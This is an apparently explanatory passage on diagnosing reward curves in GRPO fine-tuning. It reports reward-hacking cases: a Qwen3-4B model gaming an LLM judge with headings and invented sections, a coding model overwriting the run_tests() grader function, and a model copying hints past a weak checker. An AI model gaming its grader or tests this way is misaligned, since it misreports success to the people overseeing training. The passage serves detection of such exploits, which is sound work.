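GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly. If one answer in a group of eight passes a pass-or-fail grader, the group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.65. If four of the eight pass, each of the four gets an advantage of only 1. A lone success among K answers gets √(K − 1), or 3.87 in a group of 16. But while the strategy is rare, most groups contain no success. At a share of 0.001, only about one group of eight in 125 includes an answer that uses it, and the model learns nothing about it from the others. The start of the growth therefore depends on a few lucky samples, which is one reason two runs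 with identical settings can jump at very different steps.

The constant growth rate is a simplification. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives equations for plain gradient ascent on the average reward, and if the model's internal sensitivities stay fixed, these imply growth proportional to p²(1 − p)² instead. Under this law, a rare strategy spreads much more slowly at first. Going from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 38 times as long as going from 0.1 to 0.9, so the plateau is longer and the jump looks even sharper. GRPO's division by the standard deviation and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients, both strengthen weak signals, so real runs probably fall between the two laws.

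*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator in which each update shifts the log-odds of correct, hacking and other answers. The simulator was fitted to a few small training runs and used to predict the onset of hacking, the point where it reaches half of all answers, in runs with other settings. Its median prediction was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs to forecast five more with the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, which gives an idea of how much the onset varies by chance. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset, because the growth rate also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. More answers per prompt made the onset earlier. The onset also varied substantially with the type of bias in the biased-judge experiments of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward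 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

In the growth equation, k depends only on the extra reward a strategy earns, which is the sum of its extra quality and extra bias. A jump therefore shows that the model has found something the grader rewards, but not how much of the extra reward comes from bias.

### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes a reward jump that turned out to be exploitation. Su found it while training models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at maths and general knowledge. The project compared four language models under four mixtures of reward, 16 runs in all. One mixture rewarded only answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The judge was GPT-4o, using a long prompt that OpenAI had published for grading SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It classified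 each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only answers it classified as correct earned reward.

Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, stayed at its starting level under this mixture for about 400 steps of GRPO. Within a few hundred more steps, its judged accuracy rose from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

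Su then checked whether each response contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. The table gives the results for 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, along with the judged accuracy after another model rewrote the same responses with headings and bullet points. That model was told to leave the answers unchanged.

| Qwen3-4B version | Judged correct | Contains the reference | Judged correct after GPT-4o reformatting | Judged correct after GPT-5 reformatting |
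|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Trained on 45% HotpotQA, 45% maths, 10% abstention | 4.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 22.0% |

The suspect model's judged accuracy was about six times that of the untrained model, but its responses contained the reference answer slightly less often. Su calls a response a phantom if the judge marked it correct and the reference was missing. The phantom rate was 85%, or about 40 of the 47 responses that the judge accepted. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of responses, 16.0% contained the reference, and about 74% of the accepted ones were phantoms. (Su's summary states that only 6.7% of the "correct" responses contained the reference. In the table, 6.7% is a share of all 150 responses, and the share among accepted responses is about 15%.)

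Searching responses for the reference string is a crude check because it misses correct paraphrases and passes responses that mention the right answer and then reject it. But the suspect model wrote much longer responses than the others, which gave it more chances to include the reference by accident, so the check should, if anything, have overestimated its accuracy.

Judged accuracy on SimpleQA is near 95% in the training curves but 31.3% in the end-of-training sample. The sample has 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. Su calls the sample a cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the gap. The two measurements may have used different checkpoints or sampling settings, or the exploit may have partly faded before training ended. The evidence about phantoms comes entirely from the sample, so it shows that the model was exploiting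 the judge at the end of the run, but not what the responses looked like at the 95% peak.

Su tested whether the judge was inconsistent by having it grade the same responses five times. The SimpleQA scores ranged from 32.0% to 34.0%, and the judge gave between 95% and 97% of individual responses the same grade every time. The noise in its grading was therefore small, and the inflated score came from the judge's bias.

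The suspect model's responses suggested that the grader favored added structure. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had Markdown headings, against at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, against at most 13% elsewhere. The reformatting test supports this reading. On SimpleQA, adding structure raised the untrained model's judged accuracy by 12 points when GPT-4o did the rewriting and by nearly 15 when GPT-5 did. The suspect model gained 10 points from GPT-4o's rewriting, although Su's text describes it as barely moving, and lost 1.3 points from GPT-5's. On HotpotQA, it lost 4 to 5 points with either rewriter.

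The test has two small weaknesses. GPT-4o and GPT-5 know far more facts than Qwen3-4B, so a rewriter could have corrected an answer while tidying it, and Su gives no reference-match rate for the rewritten responses that would rule this out. Generic formatting also raised the untrained model to only 17–20%, well short of 31.3%, so the trained model had probably learned something more specific than using headings.

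Su then replaced the judge's prompt with five lines that ask whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference, set the sampling temperature to 0, and saw no further hacking in many later runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the long prompt caused the hacking. Only one run in 16 had hacked the old judge. If that was the true rate, there was about a 36% chance that another 16 runs with the same judge would show no hacking. The new judge also scores both training and evaluation, so an exploit that worked on it could go unnoticed unless Su kept checking the references.

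### A code grader that the model could overwrite

A grader written in code can have bugs, even if it has no bias toward particular formatting. In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. The grader ran the model's code and then called a function named `run_tests()`, which held the test cases. The researchers deliberately left a flaw that let the model replace this function by defining its own `run_tests()` in its answer. The prompt included the function's name but did not mention that it could be redefined.

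Before training, the model exploited the hole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, that is about one every four or five steps. In every run the researchers observed, answers that passed only the model's own tests outnumbered correct ones after 80 to 100 steps. Some replacement functions did nothing except return, some checked a few hard-coded cases, and others printed results without comparing them with anything.

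The growth model fits these figures reasonably well. If between a fifth and a half of answers were exploiting the grader by step 90, then k was between about 0.06 and 0.08. At that rate, the share of exploiting answers would take 55 to 70 steps to climb from a tenth to nine tenths, which would look like a jump in a 200-step run.

The researchers also ran every answer against the original tests to separate the reward from real success. On held-out problems after training, 79% of answers passed only the model's own tests. Another 14% were correct but still overwrote the function. Even if the remaining 7% were all correct, the model would have solved only 21% of the problems, compared with about 12% before training. A model trained the same way without the loophole almost never tried to overwrite the function.

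The reward changed much more. The grader gave 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, so if nearly all its answers were correctly formatted, its mean reward was about 1.1 out of 3.5. If about 93% of answers passed by the end, as they did on the held-out problems, the mean would have been about 3.3. In some runs, correct answers that also overwrote the tests became rarer late in training, while answers that passed only by overwriting the tests became more common. By then both kinds earned the same reward, so training no longer selected for the ability to solve the problem.

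### Sudden rises that were real learning

Su found the abrupt jump suspicious because real learning usually looks gradual. That was a good reason to investigate, but real learning can be just as abrupt. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained models on programming puzzles they had designed to be new. Their main test was a family of puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots. They invented the programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen a solution before. Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

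Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, because every answer in every group scored zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began with about 100 steps of partial credit, in which the reward was the fraction of test cases that a program passed. They then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The rate then rose sharply and ended close to 100%, including on 100 puzzles held out from training.

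A second experiment, on programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside moving containers, showed the same pattern. The share of fully correct programs stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 0.7. Sun and colleagues also saw it with another puzzle family and with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer. They call it grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after long training with no apparent progress. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Under its assumptions, a model that trains on tasks of increasing length gets almost no reward at each length for a long stretch, then masters it rapidly. During that stretch, training on the shorter tasks keeps improving the skills that the longer ones need.

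The ball-simulation model's success rate fell as problems got harder, which is good evidence that these models had not also fooled the grader. High scores alone could not rule that out, because training and evaluation used the same kind of tests. A trick like replacing the test function should work about as well on a hard problem as on an easy one. The model solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the difficulty it had trained on, 50% to 75% at the next level up, 15% to 50% at the level above that, and fewer than 10% of the hardest. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had only practised separately, such as a rotating container that also moves, and almost none that called for a quite different approach.

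In these runs, an independent score could have made useful training look like exploitation. During the partial-credit phase, the reward rose and levelled off after about 100 steps, while the share of fully working programs stayed below 0.01%. A customer who tracked that share as the independent score would have seen the reward rise while the score stayed flat, which is what exploitation usually looks like. But the partial credit brought the model close enough to full solutions for the later phase to find them. This was hard to predict at the time. On a harder puzzle family, the same warm-up raised the partial score modestly and the model never produced a working program.

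### Jumps that need no new strategy

Some steep rises have duller causes. One is the optimiser. Ghosh and colleagues extended the saturating curve from the previous section to allow for momentum, the optimiser's habit of carrying part of each update into the next one, and for the delay before new weights are used for sampling. In the simplest version, the reward follows

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt) e^(−ωt)

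where R₀ and R∞ are as before and ω is a rate. The curve starts with zero slope, is steepest at step 1/ω, and then flattens. Fitted to the training reward of three models on GSM8K, each with two group sizes, it gave R² values of at least 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The answer check in those runs left little for a model to exploit.

This slow start is short compared with the climb that follows, which helps to identify it. On the formula above, the first tenth of the total rise takes 0.53/ω steps, and going from a tenth to nine tenths takes 3.36/ω, more than six times as long. If the curve were steepest at step 100, it would pass a tenth of the rise at step 53 and nine tenths at about step 389. In the growth model, a strategy that starts at one answer in a thousand takes longer to reach a tenth than to go from there to nine tenths. A long flat stretch followed by a short climb therefore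 suggests that a rare strategy has spread, while a gentle S shape needs no such explanation. The quality of the fit is weak evidence for either formula, because several S-shaped formulas can fit a noisy reward curve about equally well.

Learning the output format could also lift the reward quickly. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers fail to parse and score zero, and the rest average 0.75, for a mean reward of 0.525. If the model learns to produce valid JSON every time, the mean rises to 0.75 even though the content of its answers is no better. The growth equation applies here too. Valid formatting is a strategy that earns more reward, and because 70% of answers already use it, it should spread early. To test this explanation, the customer can divide the mean reward by the share of answers that parsed. Here the result is 0.75 before and after, so format accounts for the whole rise. This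 isn't exploitation if the customer needs valid JSON, but an independent score that measures only content will stay flat, which could be mistaken for a sign of exploitation.

A grader that breaks and recovers can also make the reward jump. If failed gradings count as zero, a judge that times out on a fifth of its calls lowers the reward, which jumps back up when the calls start working again. Grader error counts will show this on services that report them. The shape of the curve probably will too, since a repaired grader raises the reward within a single step, while a new strategy takes many steps to spread.

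Batch noise is the most common false alarm. In AWS's GSM8K job, a rise of 0.15 from one step to the next would be unremarkable. Averaging ten steps on each side of the rise reduces the standard error of the difference to between 0.04 and 0.11, so a lasting rise of 0.15 would be just over one to nearly four standard errors. Ghosh and colleagues found that sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of four visibly reduced the scatter between repeated runs but hardly changed the average curve.

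The order of the training file can cause a lasting jump in the training reward. If the file has 500 difficult examples followed by 500 easy ones, and the service does not shuffle them, the training reward will rise when the easy ones begin, but the validation reward won't.

### What separates the two kinds

The training curves of Su's run and the Manufactoria run look nearly alike. Both runs trained a version of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, stayed flat for 400 to 450 steps, and then rose to 95% or more on both training and held-out questions. Su's model had learned to decorate wrong answers, while the Manufactoria model had learned to write programs in a newly created language. The length of the plateau and the speed and height of the rise would not have shown which model was exploiting its grader.

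A better guide is to consider what the model would have had to learn. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a small model could hardly have learned enough of them from a reward for answering HotpotQA questions to go from 5% to 95%. Practice can plausibly teach a model to write programs in a small, fully specified language. Customers can consider what their own task would require the model to learn before running any test. If the Copernicus model's explanations suddenly score near 1.0, it is fair to ask what the model could have learned from the reward that it couldn't already read in the policy.

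After that, the quickest check is to score answers from just before and just after the jump, independently of the training grader. The steps in between matter less, and with only two sets to score, the customer can include a few hundred answers in each. This works only if answers from before the jump still exist, so it helps to pause the job or save a checkpoint as soon as a rise looks real.

An edit test then helps to identify the cause. The customer compares the two sets, finds a feature that has become common, adds it to the old answers without changing anything else, and runs the training grader again. In the Copernicus case, that could mean adding a sentence about the Security Portal to 100 explanations from before the jump. If their average rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the judge is rewarding the added sentence. Adding a different sentence of the same length to the same 100 explanations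 would show whether any extra text has the same effect. Inserting the sentence with code is better than asking a language model to rewrite the explanations, because the model might also improve their content. An edit test can miss an exploit that depends on several features together, so a null result doesn't rule out exploitation.

The remaining check is to use prompts of graded difficulty, which suits tasks where the customer can write harder versions. Success that falls as the prompts get harder, as it did in the ball simulations, suggests a real skill. Equal success at every level is suspicious, unless even the hardest prompts were easy for the trained model. Su's curves reached about 95% on both benchmarks, from starting points of 5% and 30%. In the final sample, however, the two benchmarks still differed, at 31.3% and 50.7%, so pass rates may still vary with difficulty even when the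 judge has been hacked.

More data from the training run will not show whether a sudden jump in reward comes from grader exploitation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training never uses information about whether an accepted answer is actually correct, so everything the run records, including prompts, answers, verdicts, probabilities and gradients, has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. An alarm based only on these records therefore goes off as often in an honest run as in a hacked one.

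The proof treats the answers as strings with no meaning beyond the checker's verdict. Someone who reads them also knows, for instance, that a "Key context" heading has no bearing on whether a date is right, and that a test function containing only a return statement tests nothing. How much this helps depends on the task. Anyone who can read Python would spot the empty test function, but a confident explanation of an unfamiliar rule may look the same whether or not the model understood the rule. In that case, the customer needs an expert or a reference answer.

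## When the reward settles near the grader's maximum

Grading expert and reference answers before training shows how high a good answer should score. Without that number, a reward curve that rises and then flattens near 1.0 is hard to interpret. The model may have mastered an easy task, the grader may be too coarse to separate a passable answer from an excellent one, or nearly every answer may now use an exploit.

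In AWS's GSM8K walkthrough of March 2026, the reward settled at 0.85–0.97, probably because the model had mastered the task. With 32 answers per step, a model with a steady 91% accuracy would produce step averages spread over roughly that range, so the curve may already have been flat by then.

In one run in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers by the end of training, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers then repeated the run with audits that showed whether accepted answers were really correct, and used the results to steer training away from wrong ones. When they audited every accepted answer,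 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2% were. The checker accepts every correct answer, so these runs must have had acceptance rates of at least 97.2% and 95.2%, within about four points of the run that exploited the checker.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer a less extreme comparison in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Some runs left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the model could not rely on any single criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that played no part in the reward, graded answers to separate benchmarks. The table gives averages, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's benchmark scores are the stronger judge's scores plus the reported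 gap between the two judges.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Training reward | Benchmark, training judge | Benchmark, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 98.0 | 68.5 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 97.8 | 67.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 97.6 | 68.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 94.8 | 87.6 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 96.3 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 95.7 | 86.9 | 57.4 |

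On the science questions, the runs differ by up to 7 points under the stronger judge but by only 1.5 points in training reward, and the worst run also has the lowest reward. The dropout runs still exploit the grader, since the training judge gives them much higher scores than the stronger judge does. The table therefore compares more exploitation with less, and it has only one run per condition. The training prompts and benchmarks also use different questions and criteria, so the gap between 98 and 28 doesn't measure exploitation by itself.

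*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also compares hacking and non-hacking models on the same tasks, and the hacking models have higher rewards. But the researchers kept training the hacking models until their rewards exceeded those of the non-hacking models, so the result doesn't show that exploiting runs naturally finish with higher rewards.

### Finding the grader's ceiling

The grader ceiling is the mean score that the grader gives to answers known to be good. AWS recommends a basic version of this measurement, confirming that a response matching the reference answer gets the maximum reward. The reward function printed in AWS's own walkthrough looks for the correct number in a field called `text`, but the first example record stores it in a field called `answer`. With data in that form, the function would have nothing to compare against, and correct answers would probably score zero.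 Scoring one known good answer before starting the job would reveal the problem.

Matching the reference is too easy a test when the grader is a model judge. The judge in the Copernicus security-review job sees the reference explanation, so it would give that same text about 1.0. The customer should instead ask experts to answer a set of validation prompts without seeing the references, and run the training grader on their answers.

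Suppose the experts get every label right and their explanations average 0.72. The ceiling is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.86. If the trained model later scores 0.98 on the same prompts, the difference splits into quality and bias:

0.98 − 0.86 = (q_model − q_expert) + (b_model − b_expert)

Either the model's answers are better than the experts', or the grader scores them more leniently, or both. With 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.15 among the experts' scores, the standard error of the ceiling is about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.12.

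A ceiling below 1.0 is normal. If a judge gives a perfect explanation 1.0 on eight gradings out of ten and 0.75 on the other two, the average is 0.95, because no score above 1.0 can offset the low ones. Careful graders also disagree. The three-judge panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* matched human graders in medicine and science with macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, about as well as human graders match one another. A reward of 0.98 implies almost no disagreement, which is possible for plainly excellent answers but worth investigating.

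A model that scores below the ceiling may still be exploiting the grader, as Verma's search agent was at a training score of about 0.50. A lenient judge also leaves little room above the ceiling. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's errors almost all favoured the answer, and that at most 3.1% of the time it rejected a criterion the stronger judge accepted. If such a judge gives expert answers 0.99, no score can be far enough above that to suggest exploitation.

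The customer can test the grader by scoring answers known to be weak. If vague or partly wrong explanations also average 0.95, the grader is too coarse, and a reward near 1.0 shows only that the model has met a low standard. In the digit task, scoring a string with the right ending and a wrong beginning would have revealed the checker's flaw immediately.

### When some reference labels are wrong

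An exact-match grader has a ceiling too, set by errors in the reference labels. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 0.94. More generally, the score is

0.94 × a + 0.06 × w

where a is the share of correctly labelled prompts that the model answers correctly, and w is the share of mislabelled prompts on which its answer matches the wrong label. Even with a = 1, a score of 0.99 requires w to be at least 0.05/0.06, or 83%. The model must be reproducing at least five in six of the wrong labels, and each match is a wrong answer, so its true accuracy is at most 0.95. A model that climbs from 0.94 to 0.99 may therefore have become less accurate on the way.

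The model could have memorised the wrong labels on its training prompts. To match wrong labels on validation prompts, it must have learned a pattern in the errors or had access to leaked answers. The customer should first rule out a validation set that happens to contain few wrong labels. If 6% is the error rate for the whole dataset, a set of 20 prompts has a 29% chance of containing no wrong labels, and a set of 50 has about a 5% chance. With 200 prompts, a perfect model would score 0.99 or more less than once in 2,000 draws. The 6% estimate is also uncertain. If an expert rechecked 200 labels and found 12 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Even at 3%, the highest honest score would be about 0.97.

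OpenAI's example data shows how a learnable pattern can arise. One training question asks whether Copernicus has undergone third-party security audits in the last 12 months. The label is "needs review", because the policy mentions only SOC 2 and GDPR compliance. A security expert who knows that SOC 2 reports come from independent auditors might answer "yes". The test question about encryption in transit is also labelled "needs review", because the policy doesn't mention it explicitly. A model could learn from the training labels that only explicit statements count and apply the rule to validation prompts labelled by the same person. It would then have learned the labeller's mistake, unless the customer wants that rule, in which case the labels are fine and the expert's score was too low.

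The most direct check is to read the model's answers to the validation prompts whose labels are known to be wrong, which will number only a dozen or so in a set of 200. A model that follows a labelling habit will give the same kind of wrong answer to similar prompts. If its answers match wrong labels that have nothing in common, the more likely causes are prompts shared between the training and validation files, or hints in the prompts. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* tests for hints by replacing them with wrong ones. In its maths setting, a Qwen2.5-3B model that had learned to copy the hint failed when the researchers removed or changed it.

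A misleading question can also lead labellers and models to the same wrong answer. Such shared mistakes could plausibly lift a score a point or so above the bound, but they would have to be very common to explain a model matching 83% of the wrong labels.

### Benign reasons for beating the ceiling

A model can also score above the experts for harmless reasons. The Copernicus judge's scale gives 0.75 to an explanation with minor omissions or "slight rewording that does not change meaning". If the judge applies this literally, an expert who naturally paraphrases the policy loses a quarter of a point, while a model that has learned from the rubric to stay close to the policy's wording does not.

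| Benign explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers fit the rubric better | Give the experts the scoring prompt, let them revise, and score their answers again | The ceiling rises most of the way to the model's score |
| The model memorised labels on training prompts | Compare the model and the experts on validation prompts that do not overlap with the training file | The model's advantage disappears |
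| The grader rejected good expert answers over formatting | Read the expert answers that scored zero | Correct answers failed because of a comma, a currency sign or a missing marker |
| The model really is better | Ask other experts to compare the two sets without knowing who wrote which | They prefer the model's answers |

Fitting the rubric better is harmless only if the rubric rewards what the customer wants. If the revised expert answers score 0.97 but the experts think they are worse than the originals, the rubric is flawed.

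Memorisation becomes more likely the more often the model sees the same prompts. AWS reports that models trained on small datasets often keep improving through 6 to 12 passes. By then, a model may have memorised individual labels, so a training reward above the ceiling is weak evidence of grader exploitation unless the validation reward is also above it.

### Plateaus below the maximum

A curve can also flatten at 0.5 or 0.8. One common cause is that the model satisfies the easy parts of the grader and makes no progress on the rest, so the reward stops at the easy parts' combined weight. In the Copernicus job, a model that masters only the label stops at 0.5, or at 0.75 if its explanations are mediocre and score 0.5 on average.

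Deng and colleagues use a similar split for LeetCode problems, so a model that learned only to write code that compiles would level off at 0.5 out of 3.5. In one version, the grader also accepts any program that passes the examples printed in the problem, so a program that hard-codes those answers scores as well as a correct one.

Partial credit can make a reward plateau look like success. AWS suggests that a maths answer with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result might earn 0.8. If every wrong answer earns 0.8 and every correct one earns 1, the mean reward is 0.8 + 0.2 × accuracy. A mean reward of 0.90 then means that half the answers are wrong, and a model that never reaches the right result still scores 0.80.

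Before training, the customer can list the reward for satisfying each combination of components, and later compare any plateau with the list. The comparison is easier if the weights give every combination a different total. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a plateau at 0.5 could mean that the model has mastered the first two components or only the third. Weights of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 avoid this ambiguity. The list is most useful on services that report only the combined reward. A match is still only a clue, since other mixtures of scores can produce the same mean.

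A plateau may also mean that the model has reached the grader's maximum or the limit of its own ability. The validation reward in AWS's second GSM8K run levelled off near 0.88, and per-prompt scores would help to explain why. If the model always solves the same 88% of the prompts and never the others, the rest are probably too hard for it or mislabelled. If it solves every prompt about 88% of the time, it is making occasional mistakes, which further training might reduce.

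### What the speed of the rise adds

How quickly a run reaches the plateau depends largely on the model's starting success rate, so a fast rise can look more suspicious than it is. Under the growth equation from the previous section, the time between two success rates is the difference in their log-odds divided by the growth rate k. Going from 0.56 to 0.91, as AWS's run did, covers 2.07 units of log-odds, while going from 0.05 to 0.91 covers 5.26. At the same growth rate, a model starting at 0.05 would take about two and a half times as long.

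Once you account for the starting score, only k is left, and it doesn't separate quality from bias. AWS's run covered its 2.07 units in about 33 steps, so its k was about 0.06. For the LeetCode model that learned to overwrite its tests, k was between about 0.06 and 0.08. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the two jobs used different models and settings, but it shows that honest learning and exploitation can proceed at the same pace. Repeated runs with identical settings also differ in timing, so a moderately fast rise adds almost no information once the starting score is known.

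The share of the starting score that comes from wrong answers is more informative. In small simulations, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong before training. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. These were simple models with a fixed checker, so the percentages won't carry over to a real job. But a customer can read 50 high-scoring answers from the untrained model in an afternoon, and if many of them don't deserve their scores, that is a good reason to fix the grader before training.

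### Changes in quality after the curve flattens

The average quality of the answers can keep changing after the reward has settled. Let d be the distance between the acceptance rate and its maximum. In the equations of *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, acceptance rises at a rate proportional to d², while the proportion of accepted answers that are right changes at a rate proportional to d, as long as the other terms stay about the same size. When d shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the rise in acceptance slows by a factor of 100, but the change in that proportion slows by only a factor of 10. The proportion can therefore rise or fall while the reward curve barely moves.

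In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600, although the training reward averaged 94.8% over the last 200 steps. The best checkpoints of the three medical runs scored nearly the same, at 31.2%, 30.9% and 31.5%, so most of the harm came from training for too long.

Bedrock stops a job by default when its validation metrics stop improving, which limits the time spent on a plateau. It probably wouldn't have stopped the medical run at its peak, near step 240, because the training judge's score was still rising. OpenAI's rule of keeping the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward has a similar weakness. With 20 validation answers and a pass rate near 0.95, the standard error is about 0.05, so which plateau checkpoints are kept depends largely on chance. The customer can instead pause the job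 when the curve first flattens and independently score both that checkpoint and the final model.

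## When scores stop varying between samples

As a reward nears its maximum, the scores of individual answers have less room to differ, so their variance falls, sometimes almost to zero. With a pass-or-fail grader, most of that fall follows mathematically from the rising pass rate, so it is weak evidence that the model has learned to repeat one exploit. It is more suspicious when scores from a grader that gives partial credit stop varying well below the maximum.

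### Three quantities called variance

Scores in a batch vary between prompts, because some are harder than others, and among the answers to a single prompt. With a pass-or-fail grader, these two variances add up to the variance of all the scores in the batch:

p(1 − p) = variance of p_x + mean of p_x(1 − p_x)

Here p_x is the success rate on prompt x, and p is its average over all prompts.

Variation in the text, meaning its wording, layout and reasoning, is separate from variation in the scores. Eight explanations of SOC 2 certification could all be worded differently and all score 1. In the Copernicus job, two answers identical except for the label, "yes" in one and "no" in the other, would differ in reward by 0.5.

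GRPO computes advantages from the scores alone. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) works out the case of two answers per prompt. Two good answers both get an advantage of zero, whether they are different or identical, even if the reward includes a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. A customer who sees identical scores therefore has to read the answers to find out whether the text has converged too.

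### Why pass-or-fail scores converge

An answer that passes with probability p has a score variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95, so a model that improves from one to the other loses 81% of its variance just by passing more often. The chance that all K answers to a prompt get the same score is

p^K + (1 − p)^K

The table applies this formula to prompts of equal difficulty. AWS recommends eight answers per prompt on SageMaker.

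| Success rate | Variance | Identical scores, 4 answers | Identical scores, 8 answers | Identical scores, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

When prompts vary in difficulty, more groups have identical scores, so these percentages are minimums. With groups of eight and a mean of 0.95, the share of groups with identical scores is 66% if all prompts are equally hard and 100% if the model always solves 19 prompts in 20 and never solves the other. Most groups are uniform in either case, so a customer who knows the mean learns almost nothing more from the loss of variation. At a mean of 0.5, by contrast, the share can be anything from 0.8% to 100%.

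Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the share of uniform groups for a real collection of 215,608 maths problems, using 64 recorded attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. For groups of eight, the formula gave 44% and drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none. These figures are for a fixed model, so a job can have many uniform groups before training starts, and a customer needs that starting share for comparison.

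Bay and Yearick also simulated GRPO on 6,000 prompts, representing each by a single success rate. Over 150 steps, the share of uniform groups rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the prompts. The simulation closely matched the formula, but this was nearly guaranteed because both used the same probabilities. The simulation is still a useful example of a run with no grader weakness to exploit.

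An exploiting run follows the same arithmetic, with the grader's acceptance rate in place of the true success rate. Based on the acceptance rates in the digit-replacement experiment, groups of eight samples would have uniform scores at least 95% of the time in the hacked run and at least 80% of the time in the fully audited one. The gap comes entirely from the difference in the means.

### What identical scores do to GRPO

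When all samples for a prompt get the same score, GRPO's advantage formula becomes 0/0, and the result depends on the implementation. According to *Stable-MM-R1* (2026), the advantages either vanish or become numerically ill-conditioned, so rounding errors can determine their values. The small constant usually added to the denominator makes them zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that step. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as useful because training then concentrates on prompts that the model solves only some of the time.

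Learning also weakens before it stops. Bay and Yearick prove that if k of K answers pass, the update from that prompt is

(√(k(K − k)) / K) × (average direction of passing answers − average direction of failing answers)

where an answer's direction is the change to the model's weights that would make it more likely. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. With eight answers, it is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when seven pass and 0 when all eight do. Averaged over random groups, a prompt with a 95% success rate pushes the model about a quarter as hard as one with a 50% success rate, if the directions differ equally.

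Once every answer to a prompt uses an exploit, training stops reinforcing it but doesn't push the model to drop it either, so the exploit can persist. If one answer dropped the exploit without improving in some other way that the grader rewards, it would score below its group, and the update would make that answer less likely.

Nearly identical scores cause a different problem. Suppose a judge gives seven answers 0.75 and the eighth 0.76. The standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the eighth answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as a lone pass among seven failures would get, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. If the extra 0.01 was noise in the judge, the model takes a full-sized step towards an answer that was no better than the others.

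*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports this problem in models trained to recommend items. The reward for an item depended on how many people had named it. Because advantages were divided by each group's standard deviation, an item with a single vote could earn the same advantage as one that all 40 people named. One run on Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps. Qwen3.5-2B trained normally on the same reward with a control on length, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead also kept the reward improving.

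### Measuring collapse and concentration

Ghosh and colleagues propose two curves that track a loss of score differences, which they call advantage degeneracy, separately from a loss of variety in the text. The first is the share of prompts at each step whose answers all received the same reward. The second is the within-prompt variance divided by the number of answers per prompt, which in their theory determines how noisy the updates are.

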